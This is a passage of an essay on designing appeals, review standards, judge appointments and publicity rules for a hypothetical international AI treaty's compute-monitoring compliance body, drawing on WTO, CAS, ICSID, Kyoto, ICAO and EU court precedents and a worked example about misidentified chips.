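A compliance body's monitors could lead to a repeat of the Post Office Horizon scandal, because few people would understand the figures they produce, and the organisation relying on those figures would also control the equipment. An AI treaty should therefore contain no presumption that the monitoring system works.

With every accusation, the body should disclose the monitoring system's measured error rates, known faults and maintenance history, and a list of everyone who could change its readings. It should also disclose similar alarms at other sites, with names removed if necessary. If the same alarm goes off at forty unrelated data centres after a software update, each operator needs to know about the other alarms. The accused should be able to have its own engineers test an identical device.

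American judges and lawyers have considered a similar idea for courts. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) describes a committee's review in May of a proposed Rule 707 on machine-generated evidence. Under the version published for comment in 2025, a party offering a machine's output without an expert witness would have the burden of showing that the output is as reliable as expert testimony must be.

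Standard disclosure would let the body prepare most of the material once and reuse it. This would answer much of the objection a government might raise, that rich companies would challenge every sensor and make enforcement impossible. Critics of section 69 similarly worried that sound prosecutions would fail on technicalities. After disclosure, the accused should have to identify a specific fault that could have caused the alarm. If it does, the burden should return to the monitors to show that the fault did not cause the alarm.

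### The two missing days

The monitors flagged Company B during a routine sweep, so the alarm alone would justify asking for an explanation. The company replies that the chips were serving a burst of requests. An appeal body then reruns a sample of the company's log and finds that the surviving entries are accurate, both for the rented chips and for the rest of the data centre. Traffic hashes recorded at the time also match.

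Any illegal run would now have to fit into the two missing days on the 10,000 rented chips. At the assumed 40% of their theoretical speed, those chips could have performed about 7 × 10^23 operations in that time, which is below the legal limit. To pass the limit, they would have had to run at 58%, which is more than large runs usually achieve. To reach the alleged 3 × 10^24, they would have had to run at more than 170%, which is impossible.

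The alarm also looks like weaker evidence now. The monitors reported training on all nine days, and the rerun suggests that seven of those reports were wrong. If an unfamiliar kind of work caused the seven false reports, it probably caused the other two reports as well.

The compliance body should not find that Company B carried out an illegal run. It could find that the company failed to keep complete records, after checking whether the storage failure was genuine and how quickly the company reported it. If four days were missing instead of two, the chips could have performed about 1.4 × 10^24 operations in that time, and the body could no longer use the log to rule out a violation. It would then need other evidence, such as the customer's payments or a saved copy of the model. If it found none, the monitors would lose, because they carry the burden of proof.

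## What an appeal can decide

Suppose the compliance body finds against Company B because of a wrong number. In this version of the case, the customer who rented 10,000 chips admits that it trained a model on them, and the parties dispute only how large the training run was. The monitors took the chips for H100s. They were really A100s, an older Nvidia chip with a little under a third of the speed. At the same 40% of theoretical speed, the run used

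10,000 × 0.4 × 3.12 × 10^14 × 750,000 seconds ≈ 9.4 × 10^23 operations.

This is just below the legal limit of 10^24, but the finding puts the run at three times the limit.

An *appeal* is a second decision by another body that may change the outcome of the first. *Annulment* can cancel a decision for faulty procedure or lack of authority but cannot replace it. The *standard of review* is how far the reviewing body re-examines the first decision rather than deferring to it.

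UNFCCC's *Procedures, mechanisms and institutional arrangements for appeals* (2011), a paper by the secretariat of the UN climate convention, distinguishes an appeal, which examines whether a decision was right or wrong, from judicial review, which examines whether it was lawful or unlawful. An institution's name doesn't reliably show which of the two it provides. The United Nations Appeals Tribunal, which hears employment disputes between the UN and its staff, will correct a mistake of fact only if the mistake led to a "manifestly unreasonable decision".

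### Rehearing, appeal on law and annulment

A *rehearing* starts the case again. The Court of Arbitration for Sport (CAS) was the first to decide the dispute over the Moscow laboratory, but it mostly hears appeals against decisions by sports federations. Under its rules, the arbitrators have full power to review the facts and the law, so they can hear new witnesses and replace the federation's decision with their own. Unfairness in the original hearing usually stops mattering, because the accused gets a new hearing.

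A rehearing can also go against someone who won the first time. In January 2019 a panel of the international swimming federation cleared the Chinese swimmer Sun Yang of obstructing a doping test. The World Anti-Doping Agency appealed, and the Court of Arbitration for Sport (CAS) banned him for eight years. Switzerland's highest court then set aside that decision because one arbitrator's tweets had cast doubt on his impartiality. The court did not decide whether Sun had obstructed the test, so a second CAS panel reheard the case and banned him for four years and three months.

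In an *appeal on law*, the reviewing body accepts the facts as the first body found them and decides whether the first body applied the right rule. The Appellate Body of the World Trade Organization (WTO), which has not had enough members to hear cases since 2019, worked this way. It could uphold, change or reverse a panel's legal conclusions, but it could not collect evidence or send a case back. If its reading of the law made a fact important that the panel had not examined, the dispute could stay unresolved.

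Annulment can leave serious legal errors uncorrected. Under ICSID, the World Bank's system for arbitrating disputes between investors and governments, neither side can appeal. The losing side can only ask a committee to annul the award on five grounds, including corruption, a serious breach of basic procedure and a failure to give reasons. In 2005 Argentina asked a committee to annul an award of $133 million to an American gas company. In its 2007 decision the committee found manifest errors of law in the award and said it would have reconsidered the case if it had been a court of appeal, but Argentina still owed the money.

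A reviewer that can only cancel a decision or send it back may have to do so repeatedly in the same case. UNFCCC's paper calls these exchanges "ping pongs" and gives the long dispute between the United States and Canada over softwood lumber as an example. If the reviewer can change the decision, the case ends with its ruling.

### Fines and orders under the AI Act

EU courts have different powers over different parts of the same AI case. Paragraph 5 of the European Commission's *Article 101*, the AI Act's rule on fines for model providers, gives the Court of Justice of the European Union "unlimited jurisdiction" over decisions that fix a fine. The court can cancel, reduce or increase the fine, so a provider that appeals risks a larger one, although increases are rare and can be tiny. In a 2007 competition case, the court recalculated a fine on the chemical company BASF and raised it by €54,000,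 to about €35 million.

The court's unlimited jurisdiction covers only the amount of the fine. In *Galp* (2016), another competition case, the Court of Justice held that judges with this power can annul the Commission's finding of an infringement but cannot replace it with a different one. The same limit applies to an order to restrict or withdraw a model, which Article 101 does not mention. A provider can ask the court to annul the order but not to replace it with a milder one, such as a warning to users.

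EU judges check technical work. Under *Tetra Laval* (2005), they must ask whether the Commission's evidence is accurate, reliable, consistent and complete, and whether it supports the conclusions. The *Intel* case shows that this review can overturn a fine, but that it can take more than a decade. In 2009 the Commission fined Intel €1.06 billion over rebates to computer makers, relying partly on a calculation of whether an equally efficient rival could have matched them. The EU's lower court upheld the fine in 2014 without examining Intel's criticisms of the calculation, so the Court of Justice sent the case back in 2017. In 2022 the lower court went through the figures customer by customer, found errors and annulled the fine.

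Such an examination would probably expose a wrong operation count. But Intel succeeded almost thirteen years after the fine, and only because a higher court told the lower court to examine the numbers.

### Croatia's appeal under the Kyoto Protocol

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 limited the greenhouse gas emissions of industrialised countries. The enforcement branch of its Compliance Committee decided whether a country had kept the rules. The branch's ten members sat as individuals, not as representatives of their governments. Under the generous procedure in UNFCCC (2005), an accused state could reply in writing, bring experts to a public hearing, and reply again to a preliminary finding.

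The right of appeal was much narrower. Under Section XI of Decision 27/CMP.1, the state could appeal only a decision about its emissions target, and only if it believed the branch had denied it due process. It had 45 days to appeal to the annual conference of the Protocol's members. The conference could override the branch by a three-fourths vote of the members present and voting, but then had to send the case back to the branch.

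UNFCCC's *Procedural requirements and the scope and content of applicable law* (2011) concludes that a state had no right to appeal the substance of a decision. The conference that heard appeals was a political body, and the narrow grounds for appeal and the high majority needed to override a decision kept it from deciding which states had complied.

Croatia was the only state to test these rules in the Protocol's early years. The Protocol measured most countries' cuts against their emissions in 1990, when Croatia was still part of Yugoslavia. In its submission, reproduced in UNFCCC's *Appeal by Croatia against a final decision of the enforcement branch* (2010), Croatia explained that Yugoslavia had built its coal plants near the mines, none of which were in Croatia. Fossil-fuel plants on Croatian territory had supplied only 27% of the electricity it used in 1990. Its recorded emissions for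 that year were therefore low, which would make its emissions limit low as well.

In 2006 the conference of the parent climate convention let Croatia add 3.5 million tonnes to its 1990 figure of 31.7 million. Croatia had to keep its emissions to 95% of the base figure over five years, so the addition was worth

3.5 × 0.95 × 5 ≈ 16.6 million tonnes.

The Kyoto Protocol's enforcement branch refused to count the extra tonnes that a 2006 decision had granted Croatia. That decision covered commitments under the UN climate convention, and the branch held that decisions under the convention did not automatically apply to the Protocol. The Protocol let some countries choose a different historical base year but did not let them add tonnes. On 26 November 2009 the branch found Croatia in non-compliance and suspended it from international carbon trading.

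Croatia received the decision on 1 December and appealed on 14 January 2010, one day before the deadline. Most of its appeal was about how to interpret the treaties. It argued, for example, that Slovenia had also received special treatment under the convention after governments had adopted the Protocol, and that nobody had questioned whether this applied to the Protocol. The branch had replied that Slovenia's case was not before it. Croatia's argument may have a good answer, since Slovenia had changed its base year, which is closer to what the Protocol allows. A body hearing appeals on law would have had to give that answer, but Kyoto's rules did not require anyone to do so.

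Two of Croatia's complaints did concern procedure. Croatia said that the branch had relied on a 2006 remark in which the EU's delegation opposed using the extra tonnes under the Protocol, without letting Croatia respond in writing to the branch's view of the remark. It also said that Tuomas Kuokkanen, an alternate member who helped to prepare the preliminary finding, had belonged to that delegation. The complaint about Kuokkanen was serious, although the Compliance Committee considered that belonging to a national delegation was not in itself a conflict of interest. But even if Croatia had won on both points, the case would only have gone back to the branch, which could have reached the same conclusion without Kuokkanen.

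Croatia asked the conference to go further, by either confirming the 3.5 million tonnes itself or returning the case with a binding instruction to allow them. Under UNFCCC's reading of Section XI, the conference could do neither, although it could have used its general powers to change the underlying rules. Croatia's right to appeal was also unclear. Read strictly, the phrase about emissions targets covered only a finding that a country had exceeded its limit, and the branch could not make such a finding until the final reviews, expected in 2015.

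The conference met in December 2010 but did not finish considering the appeal. It asked the secretariat for a paper on how to handle the appeal and put it on the following year's agenda. Croatia's government decided in June 2011 to withdraw the appeal. The letter in UNFCCC's *Withdrawal by Croatia of its appeal against a final decision* (2011) contains no explanation. Croatia was completing its negotiations to join the EU that June, which may have made it less willing to dispute the EU's position. The secretariat's paper appeared in September, six weeks after the secretariat received the withdrawal.

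Croatia then accepted the reviewers' figures, and the branch restored its trading rights on 8 February 2012, according to UNFCCC's *Decision under paragraph 2 of section X* (2012). The suspension had lasted more than two years, and nobody had ruled on any of Croatia's arguments.

### Appeals from a political council to a court

Under Kyoto, politicians reviewed the decisions of a panel of individuals, which was a good reason to keep the review narrow. In aviation, governments decide first. The Council of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), made up of 36 governments, can decide disputes between members about the Chicago Convention, ICAO's founding treaty. Under Article 84 of the convention, the states in the dispute cannot vote. The loser can appeal to arbitrators or to the International Court of Justice, and the article does not restrict the grounds.

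The United States and China both belong to the Convention, so both have accepted that a court can review a political council's decisions in at least one field. Iran took the United States to the court in 1989, challenging the Council's response after an American warship shot down an Iranian airliner. Iran dropped the case in 1996 after the two governments settled.

The court has decided three such appeals, according to Foysal's *The Flight MH17 Case and the Scope of the Appellate Jurisdiction*, and all concerned the Council's authority to hear a case. In 1972 India argued that the Council could not consider Pakistan's complaint about a ban on its aircraft. In two linked cases in 2020, Saudi Arabia, Egypt, Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates made a similar argument about Qatar's complaint over closed airspace. They said the real dispute was about terrorism, not aviation. Each time, the court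 ruled that the Council had authority to hear the case.

The court also gave little weight to the Council's procedure. India had objected to how the Council voted, and the four Arab states objected that it had decided without deliberating or giving reasons. The court answered that jurisdiction was an objective question of law, which it could decide for itself, and that the Council had reached the right conclusion. A reviewer who can decide the whole question can overlook a flawed process. Flaws are harder to overlook when the dispute is about facts, because a bad process may have left the reviewer with bad evidence.

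Russia's appeal over Malaysia Airlines Flight MH17 raises that problem. A missile destroyed the aircraft over eastern Ukraine in July 2014, killing all 298 people on board. Australia and the Netherlands brought a case to the Council in 2022, and the Council accepted jurisdiction in 2023 (Australian Foreign Minister, *ICAO Council Decision on Jurisdiction in MH17 legal proceedings*, 2023). Russia walked out in June 2024 and called the proceedings a "farce" (Ukrainska Pravda, *Russia leaves debate between Australia and Netherlands in case about MH17 downing*, 2024). The Council voted against Russia in May 2025, though the American Society of International Law (ASIL) dates the formal decision to 30 June.

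Russia appealed on 18 September 2025. Its grounds include jurisdiction, the applicable law, the facts and "fatal procedural violations", according to AP (2025). Australian Aviation's *Canberra slams Russia’s ‘deplorable’ MH17 appeal* quotes a statement in which Russia complained that the Council had relied on an investigation led by the Netherlands, one of Russia's accusers, and on facts that came mostly from Ukraine.

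The case was still pending in December 2025, when Foysal wrote. The Qatar appeals took two years and raised far fewer questions, so a judgment before late 2027 would be quick. The court may have to decide, for the first time, how far to trust a political council's findings of fact, and also whether a state that walked out can contest evidence it chose not to answer. CAS arbitrators may exclude evidence that a party could have produced in the original proceedings, which is a useful rule for the second question.

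An AI treaty with a political council would have the same difficulty with any finding based on its members' own monitoring. Kyoto's narrow review would be the wrong model for such a council, because the people best able to check the politicians' view of the facts would not be allowed to do so.

### How far to defer on technical questions

Judges often trust experts because they can't follow the experts' reasoning. While the US Supreme Court was considering *Chevron*, its 1984 case on air pollution rules, Justice John Paul Stevens admitted, "When I get so confused, I go with the agency." *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) proposes a more demanding basis for trust, "deference to audit", for American agencies that use AI to make decisions.

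Under this proposal, an agency would keep a dossier on each AI system with its purpose, data, error rates, stress tests and every change. An independent auditor would verify that the agency had met set standards. If the agency had met them, a court would presume that the technical parts of its decision were reasonable. A challenger could still win by proving a specific flaw, such as a bias that the tests missed, but not by asserting that AI is unreliable. Courts would be more sceptical of an agency without a proper audit. An update that materially changed the system's results would require a new dossier entry and public notice.

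Monitoring software for an AI treaty is similar enough for the same idea to apply. An appeal body would not have to re-examine the same sensors in every case, and the monitors would have a reason to test them. Caputo's presumption is also safer than the one used to convict the subpostmasters, because the agency has to justify it and the challenger can read the dossier.

But an audit measures how well a system works in general. Monitoring software that was right at 99% of sites could pass every test and still be wrong about Company B's chip type. The presumption also depends on the auditor being independent. Caputo would use outside bodies such as the Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress. A new treaty organisation might have only its own technical staff to do the audit, so an appeal body that deferred to it would be deferring to the organisation that made the accusation.

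Two European rulings from the summer of 2025 support closer court review of arbitration awards. The runner Caster Semenya had challenged World Athletics rules that required some women with naturally high testosterone to lower it before they could compete in certain races. The Court of Arbitration for Sport (CAS) upheld the rules in 2019, despite doubts about how they would work in practice. Switzerland's highest court could set the award aside only on narrow grounds, such as a conflict with public policy, and it left the award in place. In *Semenya v. Switzerland*, the Grand Chamber of the European Court of Human Rights held by 15 votes to 2 that she had not had a fair hearing. It found that the Swiss court should have examined her case with particular rigour, because World Athletics had effectively forced her to use CAS and the case involved basic personal rights.

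Three weeks later, the Court of Justice of the European Union decided *RFC Seraing*. FIFA, football's world governing body, had punished a Belgian club for selling investors a share of its players' future transfer fees. CAS and the Swiss court upheld the main penalties, and Belgian courts then treated the matter as closed. The Court of Justice held that courts in EU countries must be able to review in depth whether such awards comply with the EU's fundamental rules, including those on competition and free movement. This club also had no real choice about going to arbitration.

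Both rulings concern legal limits, such as fair-trial rights and competition law, and neither requires judges to repeat a laboratory test. Caputo's presumption covers only technical matters and leaves the law to the courts, so a treaty could adopt both the presumption and these limits. However, the rulings weaken any claim that an accused party has agreed to a light review. Company B would have no more choice of tribunal than Semenya did, and she at least had a full hearing on the facts at CAS before the Swiss court's limited review.

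An appeal body's deference should probably depend on whether it can check the answer itself, not on whether the question is technical. An operation count is technical, but a reviewer with the chip register and a calculator can redo it in minutes, and rerunning a sample of Company B's log takes only 40 chip-hours, so there is little reason to defer on either. A reviewer cannot reproduce other judgements, such as how dangerous a model would become if somebody trained it further. On those, the appeal body should ask whether the compliance body considered the important evidence and gave sensible reasons, and should not substitute its own guess.

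### Who would catch the wrong count

Each type of review would treat the mistake about Company B's chips differently:

| Type of review | Would it correct the count? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Rehearing, as at CAS | Yes | The panel can examine the chips or their invoices and recalculate |
| Appeal on law, as at the WTO | No | The type of chip is a fact |
| Annulment, as at ICSID | Only by accident | It could cancel a finding that gave no reasons for the figure |
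| Procedure alone, as under Kyoto | Only if Company B had no chance to answer the calculation | A fair hearing can still end in a wrong number |
| EU court review of a fine | Probably | The court checks the accuracy of evidence that the company challenges |
| Appeal from a council, as in aviation | Possibly | The grounds are open, but only State A could bring the case |
| Deference to audit | If Company B can prove the error | The presumption gives way to a specific flaw |

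An appeal on law would be more useful if the monitors were right about the chips but used the wrong definition. For example, the treaty might count only the operations that chips actually perform, while the monitors counted the operations the chips could have performed at full speed. The monitors would then have overstated the run by a factor of two and a half, even though all their measurements were correct.

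A review limited to procedure can't correct a mistake about the facts, which is where Company B most needs help. Suppose Company B showed the compliance body genuine invoices for A100s, and the body heard its case, decided that the invoices were forged and explained why. Company B would have received notice, a hearing and reasons, so the review would leave the wrong finding in place.

Correcting the chip type would not fully settle the case either. The new figure of 9.4 × 10^23 is based on the chips running at 40% of their theoretical speed. At 43%, the run would have passed the limit. A rehearing panel could ask the customer for its training records and work out the real speed, or decide that the monitors had not met their burden of proof. A body that could only annul would have to return the case to the monitors, who might then assume 45%. The treaty should therefore let the appeal body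 replace a finding whenever it has enough evidence, and send a case back only when someone still has to collect a fact, such as which chips are in the racks.

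## Who hears the appeal and what is made public

If an appeal body can replace a finding, both sides will try to influence who sits on it. *Independence* means neither side controls the reviewers. It depends mainly on who appoints, pays and can remove them. *Transparency* is how much outsiders can see of the case and the decision.

A procedure can be independent or public without being both. Stalin's government held the Moscow trials of 1936–38 in front of foreign journalists but had decided the verdicts beforehand. The Court of Arbitration for Sport (CAS) used to hear doping appeals in private, and in 2018 European judges accepted that it was independent but ruled against its closed hearings.

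### How the WTO lost its appeal judges

When one member of the World Trade Organization (WTO) accuses another of breaking trade rules, a panel hears the case first. The loser could then appeal to the Appellate Body, whose seven judges served four-year terms, renewable once. Three of them heard each appeal.

A WTO ruling took effect unless every member, including the one that had won the case, agreed to reject it. But appointing a judge required consensus, so a single government that disliked the rulings could block new appointments.

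In 2016 the United States refused a second term to Seung Wha Chang, a South Korean judge on the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body, because it objected to decisions he had joined. It blocked all appointments from 2017, and by December 2019 fewer than three judges were left, according to the online journal Just Security. All seven seats are now empty.

A WTO panel's ruling cannot take effect while an appeal is pending, and an appeal to a body without judges stays pending indefinitely. Trade lawyers call this appealing "into the void". Losing states had appealed 32 rulings this way by April 2025, according to WTO figures cited in Wikipedia's *Appellate Body* article.

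The United States has itself avoided a ruling this way. On 24 February 2026 it blocked appointments to the Appellate Body for the 95th time and chose to appeal to that same empty body after losing a case (Kanth, *In a twist, US appeals to Appellate Body that it keeps non-functional*, 2026). The panel had ruled against American tax credits that favoured domestic products (Naidu, *Into the Void*, 2026). The European Union, which campaigns to restore the Appellate Body, also appealed to it in September 2025 after losing a case about Indonesian biodiesel (Biofuels Digest, *EU appeals WTO's decision on Indonesian biodiesel*, 2025).

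On 24 November 2026 Colombia, on behalf of 132 members, proposed filling the vacancies on the WTO's Appellate Body for the 102nd time. The United States refused, according to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026). It said it had identified 56 examples, from 2000 to 2019, of the judges creating rights and obligations that members had never agreed to. In USTR's *U.S. Statements at the April 21, 2026, DSB Meeting* (2026), the United States argued that limits on the judges protect the country from rules "that the U.S. Congress has not approved".

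The complaint has some merit, because members had almost no way to correct a ruling they thought wrong. Three-quarters of them can adopt a binding interpretation of the WTO agreements, but they have never done so. The judges also had 90 days to decide each appeal and last met that deadline in July 2014. But the United States blocked every appointment, which also took the right to appeal away from states that had no complaint about the judges.

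An AI treaty could let findings stand when no judges are available to hear an appeal. An accused state would then gain nothing by blocking appointments, but a state that expected to be an accuser would have a reason to block them. The opposite rule would give the accused that reason instead, so the treaty has to ensure that someone is always available to hear appeals.

### The substitute court

In April 2020 a group of WTO members that included the EU and China set up the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement (MPIA). WTO rules already let two states settle a dispute by arbitration, so the group didn't need American consent. Its members promise not to block rulings against them by appealing to the WTO's Appellate Body while it is unable to hear cases, and they sign an arbitration agreement for each dispute with one another.

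Cambodia joined the arrangement in September 2026, bringing it to 62 WTO members with 60.4% of world trade, according to The Brussels Times' *EU welcomes Cambodia to WTO arbitration scheme* (2026). Its members include Japan and the United Kingdom but not the United States, India or Indonesia.

Members of the WTO's interim appeal arrangement, the MPIA, choose a pool of ten arbitrators by consensus, and three of them, drawn at random, hear each appeal. According to *The WTO's Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement (MPIA)* (Pauwelyn, 2023), the other side responds within 18 days of the appeal being filed, the hearing takes place between days 30 and 45, and the arbitrators decide by day 90. They may address only issues that the parties raised and that they need to settle to resolve the dispute. This limit partly answers the American complaint that the WTO's Appellate Body ruled on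 issues it didn't need to decide.

The arbitrators have issued two awards. In December 2022 they reversed one finding against Colombia's duties on frozen fries and upheld three. The appeal took 74 days, compared with an average of 360 for the last 20 appeals to the old Appellate Body. Colombia said it would comply, but in September 2025 a panel was still examining whether it had, according to IELP Blog's *Some MPIA Updates* (2025).

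The second case concerned China's treatment of foreign patents. The EU appealed on 22 April 2025 (World Trade Scanner's *EU Partial Victory in Arbitrators Award in EU-China*), and the arbitrators reversed parts of the panel's decision on 21 July, the last day allowed. WTO Plurilaterals' *The MPIA*, which tracks the arrangement, mentions no third award. An earlier award between the EU and Turkey used similar rules, but Turkey is not a member of the arrangement (Wolters Kluwer's *Three Years of the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement*).

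The arbitrators have issued only two awards in more than six years. Pauwelyn, who is one of the ten arbitrators, suggests that the prospect of a working appeal may have encouraged some states to settle. This is plausible but hard to test. The narrower mandate has not ended complaints about overreach. Syam (2026), in *WTO arbitration on China's standard patents policy threatens TRIPS balance*, criticises the second award for reading into the WTO's patent rules a duty not to frustrate other countries' systems. Syam works for the South Centre, an organisation of developing countries, so concern about judges making new rules is not limited to the United States.

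Trade cases among 62 members are worth deciding even without the United States. A similar arrangement for AI would be less useful without it, because most of the leading AI developers are American.

### Appointments that survive a deadlock

A judge who wants a second term has a reason not to displease the governments that grant it. The European Court of Human Rights avoids this by limiting judges to a single nine-year term. An AI appeal body should do the same, and only the other judges should be able to remove a judge.

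At the International Court of Justice, judges stay in office until somebody replaces them. This rule would have kept the WTO Appellate Body working, but it would also have let a government that liked the sitting judges keep them by blocking their successors.

It is better to let an outsider break a deadlock over appointments. At the WTO, if the parties can't agree on the members of a first-level panel within 20 days, either can ask the Director-General to choose them, which is one reason panels still hear cases. Under Iran's 1974 safeguards agreement, if one side fails to name an arbitrator within 30 days, either side can ask the President of the International Court of Justice to name one.

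An AI treaty could give governments 90 days to fill a vacancy by consensus and let the court's President choose the judge if they fail. The United States and China might refuse to join a treaty that let the President appoint judges without their consent. One compromise would let each member reject a fixed number of candidates, perhaps two in ten years. A government could then block a candidate it strongly distrusted, but it would run out of vetoes before it could leave the court without judges.

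Drawing arbitrators at random from a roster also makes it harder to influence a particular case. If a government had two loyal arbitrators in a pool of ten, the chance of both being drawn for a bench of three would be 1 in 15. The MPIA renews its pool in stages. In 2025 its members chose five of the ten seats for renewal by lot, then reappointed one arbitrator and appointed four new ones (IELP Blog's *MPIA Update*, 2025), so a dispute over replacements would have put only those five seats at risk.

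Governments can also pressure judges by restricting their funding. In late 2019 the United States held up the WTO's budget until members agreed to cap spending on the Appellate Body. The WTO's ordinary budget pays for the MPIA's arbitrators and their staff, which spares the parties the cost but means a government could use the same tactic against the MPIA. An AI appeal body would be safer if it received several years' funding in advance.

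Negotiators who cannot agree on these questions could put the appeal body in a separate treaty. Governments discussing permanent courts for investment disputes decided to draft one statute for the first level and another for appeals, according to the UN's trade law commission, UNCITRAL (2026). Separate texts would stop a disagreement about judges from delaying the main AI treaty. But a government could then join the main treaty, which lets it accuse others, without joining the one that lets them appeal.

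### The skater who wanted a public hearing

In 2009 the International Skating Union banned Claudia Pechstein, a German speed skater, for two years because of unusual blood values. She had never tested positive for a banned substance. She appealed to the Court of Arbitration for Sport (CAS) and asked for a public hearing. CAS refused the public hearing and ruled against her. She then took Switzerland, where CAS is based, to the European Court of Human Rights, which joined her case to that of Adrian Mutu, a footballer who also challenged the independence of CAS.

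The European Court of Human Rights rejected their complaint about the independence of the Court of Arbitration for Sport (*The procedures followed by the Court of Arbitration for Sport*, 2018). It recognised that sports organisations had real influence over the choice of arbitrators, but did not think this alone made most of the arbitrators dependent on them. Two of the seven judges disagreed (Sports Integrity Initiative, 2018).

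Pechstein won her complaint about the closed hearing. Mondaq (2018) explains that because she had no choice about going to arbitration, the hearing on whether she deserved the ban should have been public. Company B would have no choice of tribunal either, and a dispute over an operation count is much like one over blood values, since both depend on whether experts have drawn the right conclusion from a measurement.

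CAS then changed its rules so that an athlete in a disciplinary or ethics case can ask for a public hearing without the other side's agreement (Council of Europe's *Public hearings allowed in disciplinary proceedings*). In November 2019 it heard the swimmer Sun Yang's case in public, and viewers could see the interpreters struggling badly with his evidence.

An AI hearing would include trade secrets, so it could not all be public. A possible compromise comes from the first MPIA appeal, where the arbitrators put video of some opening statements online permanently and kept the rest of the hearing private. State A and Company B should each be able to insist on at least that much publicity, because one of them may want it and the other may fear it.

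### What an appeal could publish

Publishing the charge makes it harder for the accuser to change the accusation later and lets witnesses come forward, but it also damages the accused before the appeal body has decided anything. The compliance body should therefore publish the charge along with its finding, whether or not anyone appeals. In the Chinese patent case, the panel's report became public only because the EU appealed. If findings were published only on appeal, an accused party might accept a wrong finding to keep it from becoming public.

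The *rule applied* is the safest thing to publish. If the appeal body decides that only operations the chips actually performed count towards the limit, operators of all other data centres need to know. The danger is that an interpretation in one case becomes a new rule for everybody, which is what the Americans complain about. The treaty could say that a ruling binds only the parties to the case, and let two-thirds of the members change the interpretation for future cases.

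Publishing the *reasons* for a decision lets outsiders check it and helps the losing government defend it at home. But the reasons can include dangerous details. Company B's customer, for example, might have found a way to train a dangerous model with far less computing power than anyone expected, and a detailed description of the run would help others copy it. Judges can usually explain how they counted operations without describing the training method. When they can't, they should put those details in a closed annex.

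It is harder to decide whether to publish the *method of measurement*. Outside engineers might notice from the description that the monitors had assumed the wrong chip, but a violator could use it to avoid detection. This risk is small when inspectors check random samples of a data centre's traffic, because nobody can predict which records they will pick. It is greater with a power monitor, because an operator who knew its exact thresholds might disguise training as ordinary work. The body could publish the monitor's general design and error rates, and show the thresholds only to the accused party's experts.

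International courts handle dissents differently. Judges at the International Court of Justice sign theirs, the WTO's rules keep individual opinions anonymous, and the Court of Arbitration for Sport does not recognise dissents. A published dissent shows that a case was close and gives later parties an argument to build on. A signed dissent also lets a judge's own government see how that judge voted. On a panel of three, people may guess who wrote an anonymous dissent, but anonymity still gives the judge some protection.

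Publishing redacted evidence lets researchers retrace the judges' reasoning, but redaction can fail. In 2023 an American court released Sony documents in a case about Microsoft, and readers could make out video game budgets under the black marker. An AI appeal body should publish hashes of the evidence immediately, so that nobody can change it later without being detected. It should release the redacted documents only after both sides have checked them.

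*Overturn rates* can show whether the compliance body is careless, but they are easy to misread. A low rate may mean that the findings are sound or that the judges are timid. The rate is also imprecise when judges have decided few appeals. If they overturned three of the first ten findings they reviewed, the long-run rate could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 65%. The body should publish the grounds for each reversal along with the rate, because the grounds are more informative than the percentage.

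### Experts without ties to AI companies

Most people who understand large training runs have worked for the companies that carry them out, own shares in them or depend on them for research money. Governments have few experts of their own. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries and found that most were weaker at technical evaluation and verification than at setting up institutions. Its contributors include academics and independent researchers, as well as people from Huawei, Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and MiniMax. That is normal for a research report, but judges recruited the same way might have to rule on their own employers.

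A tie to a company can bias a judge in either direction. A former employee of Company B might excuse it, while someone with shares in a rival would profit if Company B lost its chips.

Patent courts have dealt with a similar shortage. Germany's Federal Patent Court employs scientists and engineers as full-time judges. Europe's newer Unified Patent Court also uses part-time technical judges, many of whom still work as patent attorneys. Lawyers have criticised the resulting conflicts of interest. Full-time posts reduce these conflicts, but a treaty organisation could hardly match what AI companies pay.

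The law of the sea offers an easier solution, which is to let a court choose at least two experts to sit with the judges, without a vote, in disputes that involve scientific or technical questions. An AI appeal body could appoint experienced judges who have had no financial ties to any AI developer in the past three years, and add two technical advisers under a looser rule. The advisers would have to declare their interests publicly and could not have worked for a party or its direct competitors.

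The parties must also see the advisers' written advice and be able to answer it. Otherwise the judges could decide the case on an expert opinion that Company B never had a chance to correct.

### A timetable for State A's appeal

Suppose State A and Company B contest the finding in which the monitors took A100 chips for H100s. An appeal could proceed as follows, with days counted from the finding:

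| Day | Step | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | State A and Company B receive the finding, the reasons and access to the File | Charge, rule, and a summary of the reasons and method |
| 10 | Either of them files a short notice of appeal | The notice |
| 11 | The registry draws three judges and two technical advisers by lot | Names and declarations of interest |
| 14 | Last day to object to a judge or adviser; the rest of the roster rules within two days | Objections and rulings |
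| 18 | The judges order inspections and reruns of logged work | The questions the tests should answer |
| 30 | State A and Company B file their full arguments | Redacted versions a week later |
| 40 | The compliance body replies; all sides have the test results and the advisers' opinions | Redacted versions a week later |
| 45–47 | Hearing | Opening statements live; technical sessions closed |
| 60 | The judges uphold, change or cancel the finding | Decision, reasons and any dissent, without the closed annex |
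| 90 | Both sides finish checking the redactions | Redacted evidence and an updated overturn rate |

Company B's engineers would see the wrong chip type in the File on the first day. Inspectors could look in the racks by about day 25. The judges would then need the customer's training records to check how fast the chips ran. If the records also show that the run was below the limit, the judges should be able to cancel the finding at once, without a hearing. At $2 an hour per chip, 20,000 idle chips would cost about $24 million in 25 days and $58 million in 60.

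Sixty days is ambitious, since the MPIA needed 74 and 90 days for its two awards even though its arbitrators do not collect evidence. The judges should therefore be able to extend the deadline once, by 15 days, if they publish their reasons. The International Chamber of Commerce, which runs one of the largest arbitration services for companies, cuts arbitrators' fees when they are late without a good excuse. The treaty could copy that rule, because the old Appellate Body missed its deadline for years without any penalty for its judges.

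## Whether a penalty applies during the appeal

Sixty days would be fast for an international appeal, but Company B could complete 13 training runs of the alleged size on its chips in that time. Applying the penalty immediately would make an innocent company suffer it for two months, while waiting for the appeal would give a violator two months to train more models or copy the one it has.

*Suspensive effect* is the rule that a penalty does not apply until the judges have decided the appeal. An *interim measure* is a temporary order, such as a pause in training, that a body makes before deciding the case. A treaty can use both. For example, Company B's chips could stay switched off under an interim measure, while suspensive effect prevents anyone from taking them away during the appeal. Similarly, a firm's temporary suspension by the World Bank continues during its appeal, but debarment does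 not start until the appeal is decided.

### What the chips do in five days

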